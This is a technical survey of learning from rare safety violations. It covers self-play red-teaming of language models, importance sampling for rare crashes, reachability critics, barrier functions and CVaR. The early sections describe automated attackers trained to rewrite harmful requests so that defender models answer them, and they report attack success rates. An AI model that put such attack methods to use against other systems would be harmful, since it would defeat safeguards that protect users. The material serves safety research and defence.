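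Games like this have Nash equilibria under fairly general conditions. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's answers at equilibrium are safe for every possible prompt, provided that an unsafe answer earns −1 and a plain refusal never earns less than zero. If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's reward to −1. But the defender could get at least zero by refusing everything, so the two would not be at an equilibrium.

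The argument would fail if refusals also earned −1, because refusing would no longer be a safe fallback. Liu and colleagues note that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training reaches one. Safety here is also defined by the reward model's scores, which can be wrong.

The proof also has a gap when violations are rare, because it treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed, whereas a language model samples its answers. For a random defender, the same reasoning shows only that the average reward for each prompt is not negative. If safe answers to a prompt earn 0.1, up to 9% of the answers to it could be unsafe without making the average negative. An equilibrium strategy would avoid this on prompts that the attacker actually uses, since the defender could earn more by always answering them safely. On all other prompts, the theorem does not rule out occasional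 failures, which a threshold of one in a million is meant to exclude.

The actual training uses more detailed rewards. A separate model judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains reward for harmless answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones, and loses reward in the opposite cases. The attacker gets the reverse. It rewrites a given request, which is harmful half of the time and harmless otherwise, and gets a bonus if the rewrite keeps the original intent. The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything. Half of all requests go to the defender unchanged.

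Liu and colleagues trained five models for 200 steps each. Before training, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 74.2% of a set of disguised harmful requests. Training on fixed prompts lowered this to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2%. On another set, the figures were 16.9%, 12.2% and 8.0%. On a third, self-play did no better than fixed prompts, with 10.6% for self-play and 10.4% for fixed prompts. The model complied with 96.9% of harmless requests that look harmful, down from 99.2% before training.

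*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one model as both attacker and defender, in a system called Safety Self-Play. A judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4, and the attacker's is 1 minus the defender's. Because the score has five levels, two unsafe answers can earn different rewards, so the defender can still learn when all its answers are unsafe.

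The system also stores failures. When the defender's reward is below 0.5, it keeps the prompt, and when the attacker's reward is below 0.5, it keeps the goal that the attacker was pursuing. It then replays stored items according to

(1 − latest reward) + √2 · √(ln N / (n + 1))

where N is the number of stored items (not the number of steps, as above) and n is how often the system has replayed this one. Items with low rewards and items that the system has rarely tried come first. An item leaves the store once the model handles it well enough.

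Before self-play, six existing attack methods succeeded between 39% and 95% of the time on one model with 7 billion parameters. After self-play they succeeded between 1.3% and 3.0% of the time, or between 4.3% and 5.8% without the store of failures. The trained model refused 25% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution. This was the lowest rate among the five defences compared, but Wang and colleagues do not give the original model's rate. For another model, two tables give different success rates for the same attack, 5.1% and 10.1%.

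*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models for the attacker and the defender and adds a third, the evaluator, which learns to judge answers. The three models take turns training. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful answer. These rewards satisfy the condition in Liu and colleagues' theorem, but averaging them can hide unsafe answers. A defender that gives safe, helpful answers half the time and unsafe ones the other half averages zero, the same as one that always refuses.

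After ten rounds of training, the success rate of attacks on the largest defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on one set of prompts and from 31.5% to 4.6% on another. The defender's scores on reasoning and coding tests hardly changed.

The evaluator's accuracy in sorting answers into the three classes depended heavily on its size. It rose from 48.2% to 56.2% for the smallest model and from 97.0% to 98.2% for the largest. Even 98.2% accuracy becomes a problem when violations are rare. If 1% of answers are unsafe and the evaluator correctly identifies 98.2% of both safe and unsafe answers, nearly two thirds of the answers it marks as unsafe will be safe, so most of the penalties will fall on good answers.

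### Does the attacker run out of signal?

In a game with two outcomes, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the two rewards have the same variance. That variance limits the size of both players' gradients. When the defender wins nearly every time, the variance is close to zero, so the attacker has as little to learn from as the defender.

The attacker has one advantage because it is rewarded for the defender's violations. Rare rewards become more common as an agent learns from them, so a single successful attack, if one occurs, can restart the attacker's learning.

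Adversaries for robots and language models differ in how much they control. The dual policy controls the robot itself, and the hazards do not learn to avoid the robot, so the policy can keep driving it into them throughout training. Its main restriction is the divergence limit. An attacker of a language model controls only the prompt, and the defender still has to make the mistake. As the defender improves, violations become harder to elicit and can disappear from the training data.

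The results of Self-RedTeam suggest that this happens. During training, the attacker's success declined and the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100%. Yet the 14-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 37.2% of the disguised requests in the outside test set. The attacker had lost most of its signal while the defender still had many weaknesses. Other parts of the attacker's reward, such as the bonus for keeping the original intent, would have continued to change its behaviour, but they carry no information about where the defender is weak.

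Self-play still did better than training an attacker against a fixed defender. That attacker kept succeeding, but 86.3% of its prompts used the same tactic. When the defender kept adapting, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of prompts. Signal for the attacker is therefore not enough, because an attacker can keep winning with one tactic and teach the defender about nothing else.

In Safety Self-Play without the store of failures, the two roles stayed evenly matched. Their rewards oscillated around 0.5 with no upward trend, which Wang and colleagues attribute to each role overfitting to its current opponent and forgetting earlier ones. Both roles still had a training signal, but they made no lasting progress. With the store, both rewards tended to rise. The two rewards always add up to 1 within an exchange, so they cannot both rise there, and at least part of the improvement must come from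 replayed cases, in which each role trains on its own past failures.

Tan and colleagues reward the attacker for succeeding against several other models as well as the current defender. Those models do not learn, so the attacker can keep earning reward even if the defender resists everything. Some of its successes against them may exploit weaknesses that the defender does not share. To discourage repetition, Tan and colleagues also penalize prompts that resemble earlier successful ones. In an ablation, the variety of the attacker's prompts was 0.588 out of a maximum of 1 with both the penalty and a defender that kept learning. It was 0.514 without the penalty, 0.156 without the learning defender and 0.004 with neither. The attacker with neither succeeded 98% of the time against a weak model and less than 3% of the time against a stronger one.

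Tan and colleagues measured the attacker's progress against fixed models, and in one case its success rate rose from 22% to 68%. These tests don't measure how often the attacker still beat the defender training alongside it. They acknowledge that they have not analyzed the equilibrium and have no way to keep the roles improving at the same pace, so one role may improve too fast for the others.

None of the three language-model systems weights its attacks to match the requests a model receives in ordinary use, though Yang and colleagues do this kind of weighting for their dual policy. A defender that fails against 4.6% of attacks might therefore fail on one ordinary request in a thousand or one in a million. Training against attacks can lower the failure rate in ordinary use but doesn't measure it, so a designer still can't tell whether the model meets a required threshold.

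## Sampling rare violations in simulation

An adversary makes violations more common, so their frequency in the samples no longer matches their true frequency. Yang and colleagues corrected for this with importance weights on the actions of their dual policy. The methods below use the same kind of correction, but they change the randomness around the policy, such as the behaviour of other drivers or the errors of a sensor, rather than the policy itself. This is possible in a simulator because its designer knows the probability of every random event.

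### Shifting the noise

Treat the noise in the running example as a gust of wind ε with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and put the edge at 4, so that z = 4 and p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With N ordinary episodes, the relative error of the estimated violation probability is

√((1 − p)/(pN))

Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 3.2 million episodes. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to a failure probability of one in a billion and gets 100 billion episodes.

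Importance sampling instead draws the gusts from another distribution, called the proposal. The estimate becomes

(1/N) · Σ w(εᵢ)·Cᵢ, where w(ε) = (original density of ε) / (proposal density of ε)

If a gust is 100 times as common under the proposal, it counts for a hundredth as much. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every gust that leads to a violation.

If the proposal is a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on the edge at 4, half of the episodes end in a violation and the weight is w(ε) = e^(8 − 4ε). A gust of exactly 4 gets a weight of 0.00034, and a gust of 4.5 gets 0.000045. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 450 episodes, 7,000 times fewer than before.

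The same weights also reduce the relative error of the constraint gradient, from 5.6 to 0.065 with 1,000 episodes. The true gradient is just as small as before, but with the multiplier of 7,500 that holds the agent at z = 4, the push away from the edge is now about 1 in every batch, give or take 0.07. Without the weights, the push is absent in most batches and far too strong in the rest.

The proposal has to be in the right place, however. If its centre is at s, the number of episodes needed for a 10% relative error is

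N = 100 · (e^(s²) · Q(4 + s) / p² − 1)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x.

| Centre of the proposal | Episodes that cross the edge | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary sampling) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5,300 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 |
| 6 | 98% | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 1.1 million |
| 10 | practically all | 21 billion |

A proposal centred on 10 is thousands of times worse than sampling without a proposal, even though almost every episode is a violation. Most of the true violation probability comes from gusts just above 4, which this proposal rarely produces. It mostly produces gusts near 10, which have weights of about 10⁻²². A batch of 1,000 episodes therefore typically gives an estimate about a million times too low, so a high share of violations in the sample is no evidence that the estimate is good.

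One precaution is to draw half of the gusts from the original distribution and half from the proposal, which Corso and colleagues call defensive importance sampling. If the weights use the density of the whole mixture, none can exceed 2, so even the proposal centred on 10 needs only about 6.3 million episodes, twice as many as ordinary sampling, but the well-placed proposal needs about 1,000 episodes instead of 450.

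### Finding a good proposal

The best possible proposal is the original distribution restricted to violations. Every episode would then have the same weight, p, so a single episode would give p exactly. But constructing this proposal requires knowing p and which gusts cause violations, and the agent in the running example doesn't know where the edge is.

The cross-entropy method approaches this proposal in rounds. Each round ranks the episodes by how close they came to a violation, keeps the most dangerous few per cent, and fits the next proposal to them using importance weights. In the running example, the worst 1% of ordinary gusts lie above 2.33 and average 2.67, so the second proposal is centred at 2.67. About 9% of its gusts cross the edge, which is enough to fit the third proposal to actual violations, with a centre near 4.2. Two rounds of 1,000 episodes and a final 450 replace 3.2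 million ordinary ones. The method needs a way to rank safe episodes by danger, which a binary cost cannot provide.

As with the dual policy, the product of weights over a long episode can collapse towards zero. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) give an extreme example in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*. They simulated a car that must brake when the car in front stops, using a camera system that sometimes fails to detect the car ahead. Ten thousand ordinary simulations of 100 time steps each produced no crash. They then tried a crude proposal in which the system detects the car ahead half the time, whatever the distance. The simulated car crashed in 77 of 100 runs, and the weighted estimate of the crash probability was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

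A proposal trained with a version of the cross-entropy method crashed less often, in 52 of 100 runs, but gave an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, some 33 orders of magnitude higher than the crude estimate. It left detection almost unchanged while the cars were far apart and lowered it only where a miss could cause a crash, so its crashes were far more probable under the original distribution. Nobody can check this estimate by ordinary sampling, and its standard error, 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, is nearly as large as the estimate itself. But the crude estimate did move closer to it with 1,000 runs, rising to 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

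The product of weights does not have to degenerate. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treat the environment as an adversary that learns step by step. Their method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation, estimates the violation probability v(s) from each state s. It then samples each possible next event in proportion to its original probability times v(s′)/v(s), where s′ is the state the event leads to. If another car's acceleration would raise the danger from 0.001 to 0.01, the method samples that acceleration ten times as often, and the step gets a weight of 0.1. Over an episode that ends in a violation, where v is 1, the weights multiply to

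v(s₀)/v(s₁) · v(s₁)/v(s₂) · … · v(s_last)/1 = v(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the violation probability from the starting state. This is exact only if v is already correct, so the method alternates between improving v and improving the sampler.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on a car turning left across traffic, with a crash probability of 1.7 in a million. The method settled on an estimate after about 1,000 episodes and made 75% of episodes end in a crash. Ordinary sampling would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one crash. The estimates were still rough, averaging 2.8 in a million across five runs with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. Always reporting zero would have given a lower mean squared error. A cross-entropy method produced even more crashes, but its estimate was practically zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated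 on a few ways of crashing and missed the rest.

### The curse of rarity

Self-driving cars are the main application of these methods, because their crashes are rare and the traffic around them is complicated. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that each of these difficulties interferes with the methods used to handle the other. Deep learning handles complicated inputs well, but its gradient estimates are mostly noise when dangerous events are rare. The variance of rare-event sampling can grow exponentially with the number of random variables, so most earlier tests that used it covered only short scenes with a few other vehicles.

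One proposed remedy is to train only on critical data. If the ordinary data contribute zero to the gradient on average, dropping them leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If contributions are also typically the same size in both kinds of data, and a share ρ of the data is critical, the variance falls by at least a factor of 1/ρ, which is a million when ρ is one in a million.

This gain occurs only if the ordinary data adds noise. In the simplest estimator, safe episodes already contribute zero, so removing them changes nothing. The noise comes from learned baselines and from the uneventful steps of an episode that ends in a crash, because the estimator weights their scores by the same cost as the step that caused the crash. Filtering also doesn't add crashes to the data. Liu and Feng add that the critical data must include near misses, because the algorithm has to compare actions that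 avoided a crash with actions that didn't.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the traffic around a car to test the car. In a first experiment, a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points whenever the car crashed. Their method discarded every time step at which a crash within about a second was impossible by a conservative measure of danger, then joined up the remaining 0.7% of steps. The network learned to cause crashes from these steps, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

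The second experiment was designed to measure the crash rate as well as raise it. Most vehicles drive as recorded human drivers do, and at selected moments one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre with a probability that a network learns. At all other moments the behaviour is unchanged and the importance weight is 1, which keeps the product of the weights over an episode from shrinking towards zero. The network loses reward for each crash in proportion to that crash's weights. Large weights make the estimate noisy, and under this penalty the network learns to frequently produce the kinds of crash that are most probable in ordinary driving.

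On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 1.6 of every 10 million ordinary tests of 400 metres, and in 3.2 of every 1,000 tests with the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million ordinary tests or 91,000 with the trained traffic, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary simulations to confirm that the weighted crash rates agreed with the ordinary ones. With a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles, 156 and 117 tests were enough, compared with more than 20 million ordinary ones on each track. Feng and colleagues put this speed-up at about 100,000 times, but they must have calculated the number of ordinary tests, since it is too large to drive.

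These speed-ups apply to testing a finished car. The method also generates correctly weighted near misses that could be used to train the car, but Feng and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Learning from weaker agents

Another way to learn where a strong agent fails is to use its failures from early in training, when they are more common. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on these failures to predict failure from an episode's starting conditions, such as the shape of a racetrack, and the agent's stage of training. The network then estimates how likely the final agent is to fail from each starting condition.

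In the running example, an earlier agent with the same aim but twice the noise would cross the edge at 4 in 2.3% of its episodes. A thousand episodes would contain about 23 crossings, which would locate the edge to within about 0.1. That estimate is enough to centre the proposal for the final agent, which would cross the edge only once in 32,000 episodes.

To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues draw many starting conditions at random, which takes almost no computation, and run the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. They tested five agents in each of two simulated tasks. The table gives the median number of episodes until the first failure.

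| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Humanoid standing without falling | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |

The humanoid was trained for 300,000 episodes, and random testing would need even more to be nearly certain of producing a single fall. Restarting the humanoid from the positions that had led to falls during training took a median of 10,000 episodes to produce one, so the predictor had learned much more than which positions had led to falls before.

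To estimate the failure probability, they sample starting conditions in proportion to their ordinary probability times the square root of the predicted risk. If two conditions are equally likely but one has 100 times the predicted risk, it is sampled ten times as often. Only the relative risks matter, so if the predictor overestimates every risk by a factor of 1,000 because it learned from agents that failed more often, the sampling probabilities stay the same.

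The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. An agent that replaces an old weakness with a new one would violate this assumption, as the Road Runner agent did when it began dying in a new place. If the predictor assigns a new failure a very low but nonzero risk, the estimate is still correct on average but very noisy. If the predicted risk is zero, the estimate excludes that failure. Because the method chooses only how an episode starts, its weights cannot degenerate over a long episode, but it has no influence over dangers that arise later.

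### From estimating to optimising

The analysis so far assumes a fixed policy, but the policy changes during training, and the best proposal changes with it. A shift of 4 is nearly ideal for an agent at z = 4, but at z = 8 it takes 4.1 million episodes to reach a relative error of 10%. A shift of 8 suits the agent at z = 8 but takes 1.1 million episodes to reach the same error at z = 4. Finding a good solution therefore requires a sampler whose design depends on that solution. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) discusses this "curse of circularity" and the remedy proposed in earlier work, retuning the sampler at every step as if the current solution were the final one.

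They then show that this is not enough. They study the problem of minimising

f(x) + γ·p(x)

where x is the decision, f its average loss and p(x) its extreme risk. The weight γ plays the part of a fixed multiplier λ. For the risk to matter at the solution without swamping everything else, γ must be roughly one over the risk there, so it is enormous when the acceptable risk is tiny. At a risky starting point, the gradient is then enormous too.

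The running example shows the consequence, even with exact gradients. Suppose the solution should be at z = 6, where one episode in a billion violates the constraint. Balancing the reward gradient of 1 there requires λ = 165 million. For an agent that starts right at the edge, the constraint gradient multiplied by λ is 66 million. With a step size of 0.01, the first update moves the agent 660,000 units back from the edge. Only the reward gradient of 1 then moves it forward, so the return takes 66 million updates. With a step size of 10⁻⁷, the first update moves it to z = 6.6, but returning to z = 6 takes more than 5 million updates.

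An agent that starts at z = 8 avoids this problem because the push from the edge is negligible there. With a step size of 0.01, it moves steadily towards the edge and settles at z = 6 after a few hundred updates. Lam and Meesena call z = 8 a safe start, meaning one whose risk is at most about that of the solution. They prove that with a safe start and an efficient sampler, the number of samples grows more slowly than exponentially as the target event becomes rarer. Their second theorem is that without a safe start, the number grows exponentially for some problems, whatever the step size.

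They illustrate this by searching for an extreme quantile, a value that a standard normal variable Z exceeds only with the tiny probability 1 − q. This value minimises

x + E[max(0, Z − x)] / (1 − q)

Over 2,000 updates with an efficient sampler, nearly every start below the true quantile failed at every step size tried. Starts above it succeeded once the step size was tuned. From x = 0, a step size of 10⁻⁵ made slow progress, and one of 10⁻⁴ overshot to 5.4 on the first update. Above the quantile, the slope is at most 1, so the remaining updates could bring x back by only about 0.2.

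The theorem covers step sizes that the designer sets in advance. Many training algorithms instead limit the length of each update, as trust regions do. If the agent at the edge could move at most 0.01 units at a time, it would reach z = 6 in about 600 updates. A safe start is thus essential for plain gradient descent but may matter less for these algorithms. The theory also assumes a convex objective, in which every local minimum is a global minimum. This rules out most neural networks, although Lam and Meesena include a neural-network classifier in their experiments.

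The benefit of a safe start depends on the sampler, so it does not contradict the earlier finding that safe policies have little to learn from. If the agent at z = 8 uses ordinary batches of 1,000 episodes, it will probably see no violation until it has drifted to about z = 4, where violations are tens of thousands of times more common than intended. The first violation then moves it back more than 6,000 units. Lam and Meesena's third theorem states that an inefficient sampler can make the required computation exponential even from a safe start. In the quantile example, starting from x = 10, ordinary sampling needed batches 10,000 times larger to be as stable as efficient sampling.

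Starting safe is usually easy, because a designer can pick a very cautious policy, which in the running example means stopping far from the edge. The requirement for an efficient sampler is harder to meet, because the sampler has to produce violations that almost never occur under the cautious policy.

### Missed regions and imperfect simulators

A proposal can cover one kind of failure well and miss another. Suppose the running example has a second edge at −4. The proposal centred on 4 would almost never produce a gust that strong in the other direction. After 450 episodes, the estimate would be 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, half the true probability, with an apparent error of 10%. Nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake. Drawing part of the sample from the original distribution would eventually reveal it, but only at the speed of ordinary sampling.

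The simulator also has to model very rare events accurately. If the real gusts have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the true violation probability is more than four times the simulated one at z = 4 and 25 times at z = 6. Liu and Feng point out that the shortage of data also makes it hard to predict how other drivers behave in dangerous situations. Innes and Ramamoorthy's crash probability similarly depends on treating camera errors in successive frames as independent, given factors such as the distance and type of the car ahead. They acknowledge that their model leaves out lighting and weather. A detector blinded by low sun would miss the car in frame after frame, so real crashes could be far more common than 5 in 10¹⁵.

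More sampling cannot detect errors in the traffic model. Feng and colleagues ran their 234 million ordinary tests in the same simulated traffic as the accelerated ones, so the agreement between the two confirms that the weights are correct but not that the simulated traffic is realistic. The methods also require control over the simulator's random inputs, which is easier with virtual traffic than with the people who write to a language model.

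## Measuring how close a violation was

Rare-event sampling changes which episodes an agent learns from. A designer can also have the environment record a margin, which measures how far a state or episode was from a violation, so that safe episodes no longer all look the same. In the running example, the margin is 0.1 for an agent that stops 0.1 units short of the edge and 8 for one that stops 8 units short. The first is a near miss, which can teach the agent where the edge is without a fall.

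### What a margin adds

Suppose the agent has a sensor that measures b − a, the distance from its final position a to the edge b, which is negative if the agent has gone over. The expected distance is b − μ. Increasing μ by one unit always reduces it by one unit, so its gradient has size 1 at every z. With σ = 1, 1,000 episodes and the average distance as a baseline, the estimated gradient has a relative error of about 0.045, however far away the edge is.

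The gradient of the distance is the same whether the edge is at 5 or 50, but the sensor readings differ, so a single reading can distinguish the two cases when a thousand zeros could not. Readings also prevent the slow forgetting that affects a safety critic when all its data are safe. An agent that repeatedly stops at 3 reads a distance of 2 each time, which keeps the critic's estimate of the edge at 5.

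Raw distance makes an awkward constraint, however. If the designer requires a minimum average distance, both the reward and the distance change at a constant rate as the agent moves. The reward and the constraint then balance only at λ = 1, and a Lagrangian method with exact gradients circles around the solution instead of settling there. A distance-based cost that applies only within a warning distance w of the edge avoids this:

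cost = max(0, w − distance)

The gradient of this expected cost equals the probability that the agent ends up inside the warning zone or over the edge. The table uses σ = 1 and w = 2.

| z | Gradient of violation probability | Gradient of warning-zone cost | Gradient of distance (size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.023 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 0.0013 | 1 |

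At z = 4, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains on average about 23 near misses and 0.03 violations. Holding the agent there takes a multiplier of 44 instead of 7,500, and the relative error of the gradient falls from 5.6 to 0.31. The gradient still vanishes once the agent rarely enters the warning zone. A wider zone delays this but also penalises more safe behaviour.

### The smallest margin ahead

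In a longer episode, the agent needs to know how close it will come to a violation at the worst moment. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a safety critic to predict this. Let m(s) be the margin in state s, and let M(s) be the smallest margin the agent will meet from s onwards under its current policy. If s′ is the next state, then

M(s) = min{ m(s), M(s′) }

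because the smallest margin is either the present one or one still to come. M is a reachability value. (Yu and colleagues write it with the opposite sign, as the worst violation, so their formula has a maximum.) An ordinary cost critic uses V(s) = c(s) + γV(s′) instead, which adds up the costs c along the path.

Suppose a car's margins over four steps are 5, 2, 0.5 and 3. Computed backwards, M is 3 at the last step and 0.5 at the three before it, so the critic predicts the near miss from the start. On another drive the margins are 5, 6, −1 and 6, where the −1 is a collision. A critic that added margins would rate this drive as safer, because its margins sum to 16 and the first drive's sum to 10.5. A sum of binary costs would identify the collision, but it would give the first drive the same score as one with a margin of 5 throughout.

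The reachability value also identifies states that are safe now but lead to a violation. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a moving mass can accelerate or brake by at most 0.5 and must stay within 5 units of the centre. It needs v² units to stop from speed v, so with 4 units left it can stop from a speed of 2 but not 2.5, although the present margin is 4 in both cases. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of such methods, defines the feasible set as the states from which the agent will never enter a failure state. Yu and colleagues' critic learned a feasible set for the mass that closely matched the numerical solution.

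The backup equation alone does not determine M. If the critic wrongly predicts a margin of −7 everywhere, then min{m(s), −7} is −7 in every state with a larger margin, and the error never corrects itself. Yu and colleagues therefore train the critic towards

(1 − γ)·m(s) + γ·min{ m(s), M(s′) }

which lets errors die out but dilutes distant dangers. With γ = 0.99, suppose that the margin is 5 at every step until a violation with a margin of −1. If the violation is 18 steps away, the diluted value is just below zero, which is correct. If it is 19 steps away, the value is positive and the state looks safe. A γ closer to 1 extends this range but corrects errors more slowly.

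During training, another network outputs a multiplier for each state. The multiplier rises when the critic predicts a negative margin, which can happen before any violation. It still falls when the predicted margin is positive, so the safety constraint stops affecting the policy's updates in safe states, but the critic keeps learning from the margins in those states.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone that had to follow a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5. Part of the circle lay outside that range. The drone learned to follow the rest of the circle closely and to stay within the range throughout. A Lagrangian method with ordinary costs and a method with a fixed penalty earned higher returns but kept leaving the range. Yu and colleagues' method had more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the feasible set. They acknowledge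 that it provides safety after convergence rather than during learning.

The smallest margin also ignores how often violations occur. A path with one violation of size 1 has the same value as a path with fifty such violations. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore uses a discounted sum of costs, which reflects both the size and the number of violations. This sum gives a better signal in states where a violation is already unavoidable and the agent should return to safety with as little harm as possible.

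### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A designer who understands the dynamics can restrict each step without predicting the whole path. A control barrier function does this by limiting how fast the margin may shrink. In the form that Yu and colleagues used for comparison, the limit is proportional to the margin itself:

rate at which the margin shrinks ≤ ν·m(s)

With ν = 0.5, a robot 4 units from a wall may approach it at a speed of up to 2, and a robot 1 unit away at up to 0.5. If the robot can always obey this rule, it never reaches the wall.

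Whether it can obey depends on how hard it can brake. For the moving mass above, the highest safe speed at a margin of 4 is 2. Setting ν to 1 permits a speed of 4, which is too fast for the mass to stop in time, while setting ν to 0.25 permits a speed of only 1. No single ν gives the right limit at every margin, because the highest safe speed grows with the square root of the margin, while the rule's speed limit grows in proportion to the margin.

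A safety index combines distance and speed in one number. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use

φ = δ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·(rate of change of d)

where d is the distance to an obstacle and d_min is the smallest permitted distance. The constants δ, n and k are positive settings. Let d_min, n and k be 1 and let δ be 0.2. A robot at distance 3 that approaches at speed 1 has φ = −0.8. At speed 2.5 it has φ = 0.7, although it is still 2 units outside the forbidden zone. Each step must satisfy

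φ(s′) ≤ max{ φ(s) − η, 0 }

where η is a small positive number. While φ is negative, it may rise as far as zero. Once it is positive, the agent has to lower it by at least η at each step until it reaches zero, so the faster robot must start braking straight away.

Safe Set Actor-Critic, an algorithm by Ma and colleagues, trains a network to predict how much an action would violate this rule. Every recorded step provides an informative label, whether or not a violation followed. Ma and colleagues argue that a binary cost cannot produce a policy without violations, because the policy would lose what it had learned about the danger once the penalties stopped.

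Experiments by Ma and colleagues support this. In four navigation tasks with a cost limit of zero, three standard constrained methods still had a small violation rate after training converged. Safe Set Actor-Critic had a few violations at the start, then its violation rate fell to zero. Its return was lower than that of the baselines, some of which drove straight through hazards. In a simulated road junction, about 0.5% of its steps still incurred a cost, which the researchers attribute to other cars hitting the vehicle after it had stopped. The baselines received only binary costs, so these results reflect the extra information given to Safe Set Actor-Critic as much as the difference between the algorithms.

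For Safe Set Actor-Critic, Ma and colleagues chose the constants with a design rule that ensures a permitted action always exists. Yu and colleagues tested constants set by rough experience. In their drone task, the barrier function treated every state with vertical motion in the tested slices as unsafe. The drone committed no violations, but it flew only horizontally and had a large tracking error. With the safety index, it flew above the upper limit and then moved horizontally. A poor choice of constants can therefore make an agent either too cautious or unsafe.

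### Grading violations but not near misses

A graded cost does not help with rare violations if it is zero in every safe state. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use a signal u(s) that is zero in safe states and rises towards 1 with the size of a violation. The critic combines present and future danger:

F(s) = u(s) + γ·(1 − u(s))·E[ F(s′) ]

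If u is binary, F is E[γ^N], the discounted time to a violation that Yang and colleagues analysed in their safety paradox. A graded u helps the agent distinguish a slight violation from a severe one, but a near miss still has the same value as a state far from danger. In practice, Hao and colleagues use a smooth approximation to make the function differentiable. This approximation is slightly positive just inside the safe region, so it also gives near misses a small positive value.

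The table compares their method with feasible region iteration, which uses the binary version of the signal. The figures are averages over the last tenth of training.

| Task | Violation rate, binary signal | Violation rate, graded signal | Return, binary | Return, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 4.78% | 4.91% | 18.1 | 23.7 |
| Car | 6.56% | 0.48% | 30.7 | 28.6 |
| Four-legged robot | 8.29% | 0.30% | 10.1 | 25.1 |
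| Racing car | 83.55% | 4.49% | 25.9 | 13.9 |

The two methods also differ in their learning algorithm and in how they combine the reward and safety gradients, so the table does not isolate the effect of grading. In a simpler braking task, Hao and colleagues compared the learned boundary of the feasible set with the true one. The boundaries agreed over most of the state space but differed in regions the agent had rarely explored.

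### Equal averages, unequal risk

Even an accurate margin can mislead if the algorithm uses only its average. Suppose two policies both stop 5 units from the edge on average, one with σ = 1 and the other with σ = 2.5. The first goes over the edge in 0.00003% of episodes and the second in 2.3%, about 79,000 times as often. The average distance doesn't depend on σ, so its gradient with respect to σ is zero and doesn't make the second agent more precise. An agent could increase both its average distance from the edge and its probability of a violation.

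A natural response is to focus on the worst episodes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. If the cost is binary and p is at most α, that share includes all the violations, so

CVaR = p/α

With α = 1% and p = 0.1%, the worst ten of 1,000 episodes contain one violation on average, which gives a CVaR of 0.1. Dividing by α multiplies both the gradient and its noise by 100, just as a larger λ would, so the relative error stays the same. Limiting CVaR to 0.5 is the same as limiting p to 0.5%.

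If the probability of a violation, p, is greater than α, the worst α fraction of episodes are all violations. CVaR is then 1 and stays there under small policy changes, so its gradient is zero. With a binary cost, CVaR therefore has no gradient when the agent is very unsafe and almost no gradient when it is very safe.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the first of these cases for returns, where the worst episodes are those with the lowest return. The usual estimate of the gradient multiplies each of these episodes' scores by the difference between its return and the best return in that worst share. If all the returns in it are equal, every difference is zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. They prove that if a share β of episodes have the same worst return, with β above α, the chance that training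 escapes within n updates is at most

n · e^(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the number of episodes per batch. With α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in ten million. An agent that violated a binary constraint in a quarter of its episodes would be stuck in the same way if this were its only training signal.

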